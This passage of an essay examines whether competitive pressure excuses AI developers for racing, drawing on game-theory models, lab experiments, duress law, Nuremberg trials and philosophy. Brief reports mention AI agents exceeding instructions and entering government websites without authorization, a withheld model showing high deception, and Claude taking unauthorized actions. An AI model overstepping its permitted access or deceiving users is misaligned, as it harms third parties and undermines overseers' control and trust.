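In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, separates two claims that people often conflate: that companies are racing, which is clear, and that racing is in their interest, which is much less clear. She imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are certainly playing chess, but the event doesn't reward it, so any of them who wants to win a prize has a bad strategy.

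In her main image, several cities are hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that an enemy city will bring its horse in first. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. That other cities are doing it is not a good enough reason for a city to want the biggest horse in its own square.

Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify moving fast, even if it does others great harm, and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down. Both justifications hold only if the incentives favour racing. It is fair to question whether they do, just as you could question whether a player who says he must risk your family's lives to win a chess championship is actually in one.

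In a 2023 essay for Time, she had argued that in an ordinary arms race one party can at least win, but in this one the winner may be the AI itself. She also noted that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking money or fame may care a great deal.

Unlike Haslanger's work on explanation, this undermines the first step of the argument from structure, that the incentives would move anyone in the same position. If Grace is right, the incentives may not favour racing at all, and we have to look for another explanation, such as habit, ambition or a mistaken picture of the game. *Making Sense of the Death Race* also treats incentives as only part of the explanation, and gives more weight to wishful thinking and to a professional culture that has grown used to extreme risks. It notes that OpenAI's founders did not start out by saying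 that China would otherwise get there first.

But if one company wrongly believes that it must race, a better-informed company may then have a real reason to race too. In a stag hunt, Rosa has to worry about Ravi running the lights whether he has good reasons or has misunderstood the pay scheme. Grace's distinction is most useful for criticizing the first developer to speed up and any developer that never checked whether the others would stop.

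### When stopping would serve a state's own interest

Developers and governments often cite the contest between the United States and China as well as rivalry between companies. Roussel and colleagues examine whether two such states could each have a selfish reason to stop racing. In their model, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses puts maximum effort into safety and moves more slowly, but it may still win. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything.

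Suppose the two states are equally capable and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. At the lowest uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot, their formulas imply that both states race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state does best to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so the game is a stag hunt. Above 8.9 times, each does best to pause even if the other races. If the loser would keep 30% of the value of winning, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

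The two models give different results at the highest stakes. In the LessWrong model, holding back against a rival that races is never the better choice, because it guarantees the rival's victory and leaves the danger unchanged. In the other model, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins, there is no catastrophe. Which assumption is better depends on whether a cautious developer can stay competitive.

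The model also includes a less reassuring case, in which the leader does best to pause but the laggard does best to race because it sees a chance to overtake. The temptation to cut corners is strongest when the states are nearly level. If the same holds for companies, the leading American developers face a strong temptation to cut corners, since by Amodei's account they are nearly level.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's interest. They concede that there is limited room for one now, but argue that the room is growing because people increasingly recognise the danger. The open letters, opinion polls and summits they cite are decent evidence of public concern but weaker evidence of what governments would give up. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a shorter essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, they explain that the usual comparison with weapons fails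 because a missile mainly harms the enemy, while an out-of-control superintelligence also threatens whoever built it.

### The problem of trust

The best-known case for racing is compatible with all of this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also see that a lead of a few months could become permanent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him calling any arms-control agreement "extremely unstable" because a party could too easily break out of it. The writer Hunter Ash adds that a country can build nuclear weapons without ever firing them, but building AGI is the same act as "firing" it. A country that finds out too late about a rival's secret project has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

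Ash's figure follows only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good, since W/(W+d) is one half when d equals W. Aschenbrenner's argument is harder to answer. He could grant that the race is a stag hunt and still predict that everyone will race, because nobody can be sure enough that the others will hold back. According to the LessWrong post itself, "the hard part is verification and assurance".

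Other critics doubt that the prize is as large as Aschenbrenner thinks. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), he seems to assume that America could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and that it could then intimidate or overthrow the government in Beijing with acceptable losses. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Simple models leave this out because both players choose at the same moment and neither can influence the other.

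On the opposing side, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperation would bring the most growth but both end up sabotaging each other. Because Root assumes a prisoner's dilemma from the start, this result is no independent evidence that the two countries are in one.

In recent models of competing firms, secrecy is a large part of what makes restraint difficult. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at its own rate. When the risk of disaster and the other stakes are low, only racing is an equilibrium. At middling levels both racing and restraint are equilibria, and at high levels only restraint is. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most advanced systems for a while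 before release. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that at high risk each firm would stop if and only if its rivals did. When firms cannot monitor one another well, they enter a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that another will give up first.

A developer that cannot see what its rivals are doing has a better excuse than one that could have looked. But each developer partly controls how easily rivals can see its own work. A developer that keeps its best models secret and then says nobody in the industry can trust anybody has helped create that distrust.

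### An AI race for small prizes

People may not do what the incentives favour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online volunteers, who each ran an imaginary company in a technology race. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points in that round. Two safe players got 1 point each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player got 0.6.

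Each race lasted at least five rounds. From the end of the fifth round, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner who had played unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds the winner had played unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338.

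The three maximum risks create different games. The table shows the points a player could expect if both players kept to one policy for nine rounds, and the share of choices in each group that were actually unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
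| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

At 10%, unsafe play is the better policy whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs are those of a stag hunt. The players' behaviour hardly reflected this difference. In the 10% group, more than a third of choices were safe, although unsafe play paid more. In the other two groups, more than half were unsafe, although two players who trusted each other would have earned at least twice as much by staying safe.

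One reason may be that players could change course every round. A single unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize against a rival who always plays safe, and it carries a setback risk of only about 10% even in the 90% group. When Fernández Domingos and Han included strategies that copy the rival's last move, always playing safe was not an equilibrium at any of the three levels. At 90%, the only equilibrium was to start safe and then copy the rival's last move.

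The researchers had predicted that people would play safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. They found no evidence for either. They added the 10% group later, and its extra unsafe play was only just statistically significant. When they looked for other patterns, the rival's previous move was the best predictor. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. In the analysis they had registered in advance, the link was weaker and narrowly missed significance. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, appears clearly only when both players had just played safe, and then in only one of the two main analyses that allow for it.

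If the link with the rival's last move is real, it fits a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma. Many players seem to have been willing to hold back as long as their rival did, rather than simply taking an advantage regardless.

### Does competition make people behave worse?

Every player in that experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how the same people would have behaved without one. The players also risked only their own winnings. A test of whether competition makes people treat others worse would need a comparison group without rivals and someone other than the players who could lose.

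In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) invited research teams to design tests of whether competition affects moral behavior, and ran 45 of the designs at once with 18,123 online participants. Each design compared a group in competition with a control group. In one, people received £0.10 for each puzzle they said they had solved, so anyone could gain by lying. Those in the competition group could earn an extra £0.70 by reporting more than another participant. Other teams measured gifts to charity or generosity towards other players.

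On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor will have behaved worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. Results varied a good deal between designs, with clear evidence that competition made people behave worse in four and better in one. In the half of the designs that the teams had rated more highly, the average effect was not statistically significant.

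If competition left people no choice, we would expect a larger effect than this. But the sums were tiny, the participants were strangers, and results varied enough between study designs that a harsher form of competition could have a much larger effect.

### What differences between people show about compulsion

People in the laboratory race did not mostly make the same choice. They should have if the incentives of a race would move anyone, as the argument from structure claims.

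But one person's resistance doesn't prove that another could have resisted. The volunteers faced the same rules, but £2 may have meant much more to some than to others, and some of the safe choices may have come from confusion or boredom. Nor would it prove compulsion if all the volunteers had made the same choice. Nearly everyone would pick up a £20 note from an empty pavement, though nothing forces them to. Differences in behaviour count against the claim that the pressure is irresistible for people in general. To excuse a particular person who gave in, we would also need to know what that person stood to lose by resisting.

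These results are even harder to apply to companies. A volunteer who played safe lost at most a few pounds and could not go bankrupt, whereas a developer that holds back may lose customers, staff and investors. Even if half of all executives would choose caution, boards may replace them or their companies may shrink, until most executives left at the frontier are those who chose speed. The factory owner in Scott Alexander's essay faces this kind of selection, but neither experiment includes it. Such selection could make companies behave far more uniformly than people do.

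In other ways, companies are freer than the volunteers, who had two buttons, two minutes for each decision and no chance to talk to their rivals. Executives can take months over a decision, let outsiders inspect their work, negotiate with competitors within the limits of competition law, and ask governments for rules that bind everyone. A developer who claims that the race left only one choice has to explain why it couldn't take any of these options, as well as why it had to keep training.

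There are too few frontier developers for a proper experiment, and they face different pressures, since a company with a strong product can survive a delay that would ruin a weaker one. Anthropic's six-week training delay is evidence that it could wait at least that long despite the race. Whether it could have waited six months depends on how large the losses would have been, and the payoffs in these models are assumed rather than measured.

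## When is competitive pressure strong enough to excuse?

A developer that says stopping alone would ruin it is offering the excuse that holding back would have required too great a sacrifice. Philosophers and judges have long had to decide how great a sacrifice people can be expected to make, though usually in cases where the danger was a storm or a gunman.

### The captain and his cargo

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle considers a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody wants to throw goods away, but any sensible captain would do it to save himself and his crew. Aristotle calls such acts mixed, though closer to voluntary than involuntary, because the captain chooses what to do at the time and moves his own limbs. We don't blame him, since he made a good choice among bad options, and that justifies what he did without any need for an excuse.

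Aristotle thinks that someone who does wrong under a strain nobody could bear may deserve pardon, though not praise. But he also thinks some acts are so bad that we should die rather than commit them. He finds it absurd that Alcmaeon, a character in a play by Euripides, claims circumstances forced him to kill his mother.

The captain gives up property to save lives, whereas a developer that cuts safety work to keep up with its rivals protects its business by adding to a danger that falls mostly on other people. The developer is more like a captain who keeps all his cargo and lightens the ship by leaving the lifeboats behind. He may badly need the money, and nobody will drown if the weather holds, but his passengers would still want to know how great that need was.

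### Why losing money is not normally duress

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to draw on, has a modern version of Aristotle's pardon. Under section 2.09, a person has a defence if someone coerced him into a crime by using or threatening unlawful force against him or someone else, and a person of reasonable firmness in his situation could not have resisted. He loses the defence if he recklessly put himself in a situation where such coercion was probable.

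These are conditions for escaping a criminal conviction, and racing to build AI is not a crime. They still help us judge moral blame, because they distinguish different things people can mean by "we had no choice."

Competition does not meet the requirement of unlawful force, because a rival that releases a better model has threatened nobody and has done what markets are supposed to encourage. The section also covers only force against people, so executives could not use this defence even if a blackmailer threatened to bankrupt their company. There is good reason to be strict about money, since almost every business is under financial pressure. If that were enough, a factory could be excused for poisoning a river because it was struggling financially.

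Morality may be less strict than the Code on this point. If Rosa's children will go hungry unless she runs red lights, that may put as much pressure on her as the threat of a beating, and it hardly matters that nobody is breaking the law to pressure her. The Code covers some of these pressures in a separate section on choosing between evils, but that section applies only if the person acts to avoid a greater harm than the one the law seeks to prevent. A developer that relied on it would be arguing that its racing makes the world safer, rather than that it would be ruined if it didn't race.

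The test of reasonable firmness is harder for developers to pass than it looks. How much pressure a reasonably firm person can resist depends on what they are being pressured to do. Most of us would forge a signature under a threat that would not make us maim a stranger. Some executives put the chance of a civilizational catastrophe from AI at 10% or more, and hardly any pressure could excuse them for developing it, at least if their own company adds appreciably to that chance.

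A company's executives feel the fear and pressure, not the company itself. If it fails, they lose their jobs, their reputations and perhaps a fortune in shares. Investors, customers and junior staff lose something too, and executives have duties to them. But investors knew they could lose money when they bought their shares, while most of the people exposed to the company's models never agreed to the risk.

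### Industrialists who pleaded necessity

After the Second World War, American military tribunals at Nuremberg tried German industrialists for using forced labour, and several pleaded necessity, arguing that they had no choice.

Friedrich Flick, who controlled a group of coal and steel companies, stood trial with five colleagues in 1947. The tribunal found that the Nazi state set production quotas, supplied forced labourers to meet them, and was ready to savagely punish anyone who obstructed the programme. It accepted necessity as a defence to the forced labour charge for four of the six men, but not for Flick and Bernhard Weiss. With Flick's knowledge and approval, Weiss had sought a larger quota of freight cars for one of their plants and obtained Russian prisoners of war to help build them, neither of which the state had required.

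The tribunal that tried Alfried Krupp and eleven others in 1948 was less receptive, and it convicted eleven of the twelve. It asked whether each man had really believed he was in danger and whether the danger had overpowered his will. A defendant who wanted what the regime wanted could not plead that the regime had compelled him, and the judges found that Krupp's firm had been eager for forced labour. The judges thought that, by refusing, Krupp would at most have lost control of his plant and the other men their positions, and they did not accept that the defendants could protect these by harming workers who had no choice.

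The two judgments differ partly because the judges read the evidence differently, but in both cases a man lost his excuse by going further than the pressure required. A developer's excuse may similarly depend on whether it went further than competition required. A company that shortens its testing because a rival has just released a stronger model has a better excuse than one that does so to get ahead. A company already in the lead can hardly say it needs to catch up, though it may fear being overtaken.

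This comparison is limited, like the one with Eichmann, because Flick and Krupp took part in atrocities and developers do lawful work. But the industrialists lived in a police state, and AI companies face no comparable threat from their competitors. The cases can't show that developers are to blame for racing, but they do suggest that losing a business, without any danger to its owners' lives or liberty, is a weak excuse for serious harm to others.

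### When everyone else is doing it

Duress may be the wrong model for ordinary business, where the usual plea is that everyone else does the same. The ethicist Ronald Green's 1991 article *When Is "Everyone's Doing It" a Moral Justification?* proposes five conditions under which this plea can succeed. They mainly concern how much a person or their dependents would lose if the person held back, whether holding back would reduce the harm at all, and whether joining in would make the practice worse or more common. Green's test doesn't require a threat of force, so it is easier to meet than duress. It also justifies the conduct rather than merely excusing it, so someone who meets it has done nothing wrong.

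Competitive pressure is a good excuse in a rug market where every seller asks for double the price he expects. If one seller asked for the true price, customers would haggle him down to a loss, and his honesty would protect nobody, since every buyer knows the custom. A developer that picks the most flattering benchmarks for its product launch may be in much the same position, as long as its customers know that developers do this.

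A developer that cuts safety work because its rivals have done so will struggle to show that keeping up that work would have achieved nothing, even if it would have lost a lot by doing so. Suppose it reduces its testing of a new model from two months to two weeks. Keeping to two months would not have made its rivals' models any safer, but the developer might have caught a fault in its own. Each developer that cuts its testing adds a danger of its own and gives the others a reason to cut further, since they watch one another closely.

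The philosopher Joseph Heath gives a broader account of what competition permits in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) and earlier essays. He compares markets to sports and trials, in which people may treat their opponents in ways that would be unkind elsewhere. A shop may lure away its neighbour's customers until the neighbour goes bankrupt. Society allows this because competition tends to give everyone better goods at lower prices, and it allows only the kinds of competition that serve that purpose. The permission therefore doesn't cover a firm that profits by pushing its costs onto outsiders or by exploiting what its customers cannot see.

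On this account, Rosa may buy a lighter bicycle and learn every shortcut in the city, but she may not run red lights. Likewise, a developer may undercut its rivals' prices, hire away their researchers and build a better product. It may not save money by dropping work that protects people outside the company, because those people would then bear the risk. Some safety work is wasteful, though, and a developer that drops a test because it never finds anything has only become more efficient.

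A serious objection is that a firm that pays for other people's safety may go under and leave the market to firms that don't. This objection concerns what happens to the public when careful firms disappear. If a careless firm of about the same size would have taken over the careful firm's customers, that might justify staying in business, but it doesn't make the careful firm's own losses weigh more heavily against other people's safety.

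### What Anthropic and OpenAI did alone

How much a developer would actually lose by holding back matters both to Green and under the law of duress. The two leading American developers each held back unilaterally several times in 2026, which provides some evidence of how large that loss is.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its model work over safety concerns in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough and it did not need to slow down. The journalist Alex Heath (2026) reported in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, was on hold. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

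In late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after its agents exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization. Days later it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called this a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had scrapped a release planned for October. The company's head of safety systems said the model showed high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what users asked for.

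Anthropic also paused some training after its model Claude took unauthorized actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Without waiting for its rivals, Anthropic also committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said his company would match this commitment.

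The two companies then began to publish figures they had normally kept secret. In November, Pachocki released OpenAI's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text after the first stage of its training, so a lower figure is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham observe in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the figures cover 13 models and have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the losses gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and said he was "responding in kind".

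Twice, one company took a step that might have helped its rival, and the rival followed. Players in a stag hunt would hope to build trust this way, though a company gives up much less by publishing a graph than by stopping a training run.

### How much could they afford?

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) partly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it sets the company back in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

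The six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run is the clearest test, and Anthropic seems to have managed it easily. When Alex Heath wrote about OpenAI's pause in August, he thought the market would have reacted strongly if the company had been listed. Anthropic was listed by the end of November, and its shares rose about 8% on the morning it announced the delay, according to Reuters figures relayed in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else, but the rise gives no sign that they thought the delay would be ruinous.

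Anthropic was also in a strong position to begin with. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it was winning the race, had just finished two profitable quarters in a row, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its position was much safer than that of the factory owner who goes bankrupt if he raises wages. But a company can be profitable for six months and still depend on investors who expect it to stay ahead.

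The delay may have been a small sacrifice because it had little effect on the pace of AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model to estimate that it will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. He expects a larger effect from another Anthropic experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. If Anthropic kept to this wait throughout a rapid acceleration of AI research, he predicts it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for the same wait, which Lifland estimates would gain about two months.

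Outsiders cannot be sure that the delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would now use its computers for the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work.

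If the delay set Anthropic back only a few days, it doesn't show that the company could survive a year's halt or that it is very willing to bear losses. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra is similarly ambiguous. The company gave up a finished model, but it had already trained a successor, GPT-6.2, by late November, so the loss may have been small.

These cases do undermine a cruder version of the excuse, that any restraint means ruin. A developer can show more or less restraint, and the threat of ruin excuses it only from the amount that would have ruined it. If it could have survived six more weeks of testing, it can't excuse skipping them by saying that two years would have ruined it. Only the developer has the accounts that would show how much it could have survived, so it is reasonable to expect some figures when it pleads ruin.

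### "Go ahead and slow down"

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down and asked for government help in coordinating it. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were free to do it themselves. He argued that they were the frontier, so they could agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want to. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. Sacks added in an interview, relayed by the Chinese news report *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (凤凰网, 2026), that making their products safe was a basic duty and that the companies seemed to be bargaining over it.

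Sacks is right about that duty. A developer needs no agreement with anyone else to test its own model properly, secure it against theft or withhold it when it deceives people. All the steps that Anthropic and OpenAI took alone in 2026 support him.

His reply is a weaker answer to the race itself. He suggests that the companies agree not to build superintelligence, but such an agreement between competitors might get them into legal trouble. He also opposed an industry-wide slowdown. Although he described the market as a duopoly, Google, SpaceX and several Chinese companies could carry on if Anthropic and OpenAI stopped.

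The companies answer that they have done some things alone but need coordination and legal cover to go further. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that within a week four consumers had sued both companies, along with Google and SpaceX's AI business, for allegedly agreeing to slow down. The suit may fail, but it shows that the worry about antitrust law was more than a pretext.

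Even so, that worry can excuse only a failure to coordinate. Antitrust law does not stop a company from deciding on its own to train more slowly or test for longer. Developers also have options between acting alone and signing a pact. Pachocki proposed that each developer separately adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it does not capture what models learn from reinforcement learning.

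Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, partly supports both sides. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down, which is close to what the companies say. But he said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing, and a company can install those without anyone's permission.

### Pleading a race one helped to start

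The last condition in section 2.09 concerns how a person came to be under pressure. In *R v Sharp*, an English case from 1987, a man joined a gang that robbed post offices. He said he had wanted to pull out when he saw the guns, but that the leader had threatened to kill him. The gang then shot a sub-postmaster dead. The court refused him the defence of duress because he had joined voluntarily, knowing what kind of gang it was.

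OpenAI's founders knew about race dynamics too. In a May 2015 email that later came out in litigation, Altman told Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI no matter what, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI that December. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern about a competitive race that left no time for safety precautions, and promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to success before it did. Some of its senior researchers later left and started Anthropic. So each company was founded partly because its founders did not fully trust a rival, and each added to the competition the others faced.

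But a developer can foresee competitive pressure without being reckless in joining the race. A firefighter who enters a burning house foresees the danger, and we don't say she has only herself to blame if she is trapped. Amodei says Anthropic was meant to make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without the company, by showing that responsible practices were possible and pressing others to copy them. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. If the founders had good reason to expect a net benefit, they were not reckless in joining the race. Whether they did depends on the case for having a careful developer at the frontier. Either way, the company has to keep trying to reduce the risk, since that was its reason for joining.

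A developer can also lose its excuse by keeping the race going, as Rosa would if she campaigned against a rule that made every courier stop. Axios reports that the legislator Alex Bores has made a similar charge against OpenAI over its efforts against mandatory state audits. In 2024 the company also opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Opposing a particular bill is not always wrong, since some bills would do more harm than good. But Joseph Heath holds that firms should not fight regulation meant to correct market failures. A developer that asks for rules in general while fighting each actual proposal has a weak claim to be trapped by the lack of rules.

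Talk can also add to the pressure. The philosopher David Danks argues that the companies themselves generate much of the narrative of a race. An executive may tell investors and officials that a rival is only months behind, and then cite their alarm as a reason to hurry. It is hard to say how much of the pressure arises this way. Some of it would exist without such talk, because customers can see for themselves when a competitor releases a better model. To the extent that Danks is right, though, developers could reduce the pressure they complain about by speaking more carefully.

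Latecomers can reply that they didn't start the race. That is a fair answer to the charge of creating it, but entering late strengthens the charge that they exposed themselves to competitive pressure. Someone who enters now can see how competition affects safety, which a founder in 2015 had to guess. More entrants may also make the race more dangerous, as they do in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

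Those who tried to slow the race have a better reply. If Rosa has asked the city for enforcement, obeyed the traffic lights whenever she could afford to, and told the other couriers that she would stop if they did, she has done much of what we could ask of someone in her position. The strength of her excuse then depends on how much she stood to lose. OpenAI can point to its pauses and to the figures it published despite some harm to itself, but it also has to answer for its lobbying. Anthropic can point to its evaluators, its delayed training run and its calls for binding rules. But it called for the whole field to slow down only in September 2026, a month after insisting that it had no need to slow down itself.

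## Does it matter that someone else would have built it?

Even a developer that could stop at little loss to itself may ask what good it would do if a rival then built much the same system. This is the replacement argument, the claim that an act is harmless or blameless because someone else would have done the same. It goes further than the second step of the argument from structure. Even if no developer could end the race by stopping, one that stopped might still make it slower or less dangerous, but according to the replacement argument, stopping would change nothing.

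### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Utilitarianism for and against*, Smart and Williams (1973) disagree about whether consequences alone make an act right or wrong. Williams, who thinks they don't, tells a story about George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who will probably pursue the research more keenly.

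Utilitarians judge an act by its effects on everyone's welfare. Williams thinks they would tell George to take the job and find the answer obvious, but he believes that answer is wrong. People build their lives around certain commitments, and opposition to these weapons may be one of George's. Williams finds it absurd to expect a man to drop such a commitment whenever other people's plans make that the most useful thing to do. He thinks utilitarianism leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does".

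Williams allows that refusing to take part in something terrible may sometimes be wrong. In a companion story, Jim, a botanist, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams supposes that Jim probably should accept, though he doesn't think this is obvious. He also says that thinking about people's commitments does not by itself settle such dilemmas.

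An engineer who believes that nobody should build frontier AI is in much the same position as George. Williams gives her a reason to refuse the work even if the company could quickly replace her. He offers much less to critics of a company whose executives want to build frontier AI. Those executives would not be betraying a commitment by building it, so any objection to what they do has to rest on other grounds.

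Jim's story also bears on who is responsible if a developer stops and a rival carries on. Williams remarks that if Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. In the same way, a developer that stops does not make its rival build anything, because the rival has its own plans and could change them.

### What the weapons scientist leaves out

Jonathan Glover's essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) discusses a similar scientist but considers only consequences. Glover points out that many other people could use the scientist's defence that someone else would do the job anyway. Somebody will always take a job as a hired killer, a gas chamber overseer at Bergen-Belsen or a torturer for the South African police. Hardly anyone would accept the excuse from them, but it is surprisingly hard to say what is wrong with it if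 only consequences matter.

Glover doubts that the common reply, which is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, helps. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he points out that a full description of the scientist's act must include the equally qualified replacement who is waiting. If every scientist in exactly that position took the job, there would be no more weapons research than if they all refused. Leaving out the replacement gives a more comfortable answer, but it can also lead to disastrous recommendations, such as disarming alone when other countries will not.

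Glover himself replies that the scientist has counted only one effect of taking the job. If he refuses, he can look for more useful research, while the person who replaces him might have done nothing especially useful elsewhere. His refusal may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among his colleagues. A disappointed applicant would not have that effect, because he would only grumble about the shortage of jobs. If the scientist takes the job planning to work as slowly as he can get away with, he will have to keep up a lie for years and may become less honest in the rest of his life.

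Some of these effects can reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. A resignation could work similarly if it prompts colleagues to speak up. Anthropic could presumably find someone to take over Jacob Coxon's research, but a successor would not have issued the public warning that Evan Hubinger then backed.

Glover admits that side effects do not always favour refusal. They may favour taking the job if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to feed and has almost no chance of other work. In that case Glover would not tell him to refuse merely to keps his hands clean. If refusing makes things worse, other people will probably suffer for it. Glover therefore rejects the principle, quoted by Solzhenitsyn in his Nobel lecture, that lies may come into the world but not through me. He suspects that we admire people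 who live by this principle and then wrongly infer that whatever they do must be right.

### When two causes are each enough

Suppose two men, X and Y, shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Philosophers call an outcome like this overdetermined, because it has several causes and each was sufficient. Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. The victim would still have died without X's shot, and the same is true of Y's, so by this test neither man caused his death.

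Parfit (1984) discusses this case in *Reasons and Persons*, in the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". One of the mistakes is to assume that if an act is wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that act can count. He proposes that an act can also be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To exclude bystanders, he defines the group responsible as the smallest group for which the harm would not have happened if all its members had acted differently. The victim would have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but X and Y acting differently would have been enough, so Astaire is not in the group.

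The test of causation itself can be repaired. In *What We Together Do*, a later draft, Parfit (1988) quotes the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who thought that in such cases one has to ask what was sufficient for the harm as well as what was necessary. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed this into a test under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. X's shot, his aim and the victim's position were together enough to kill the victim, even leaving out Y, and without X's shot the rest of that set would not have been enough. X's shot was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so was Y's.

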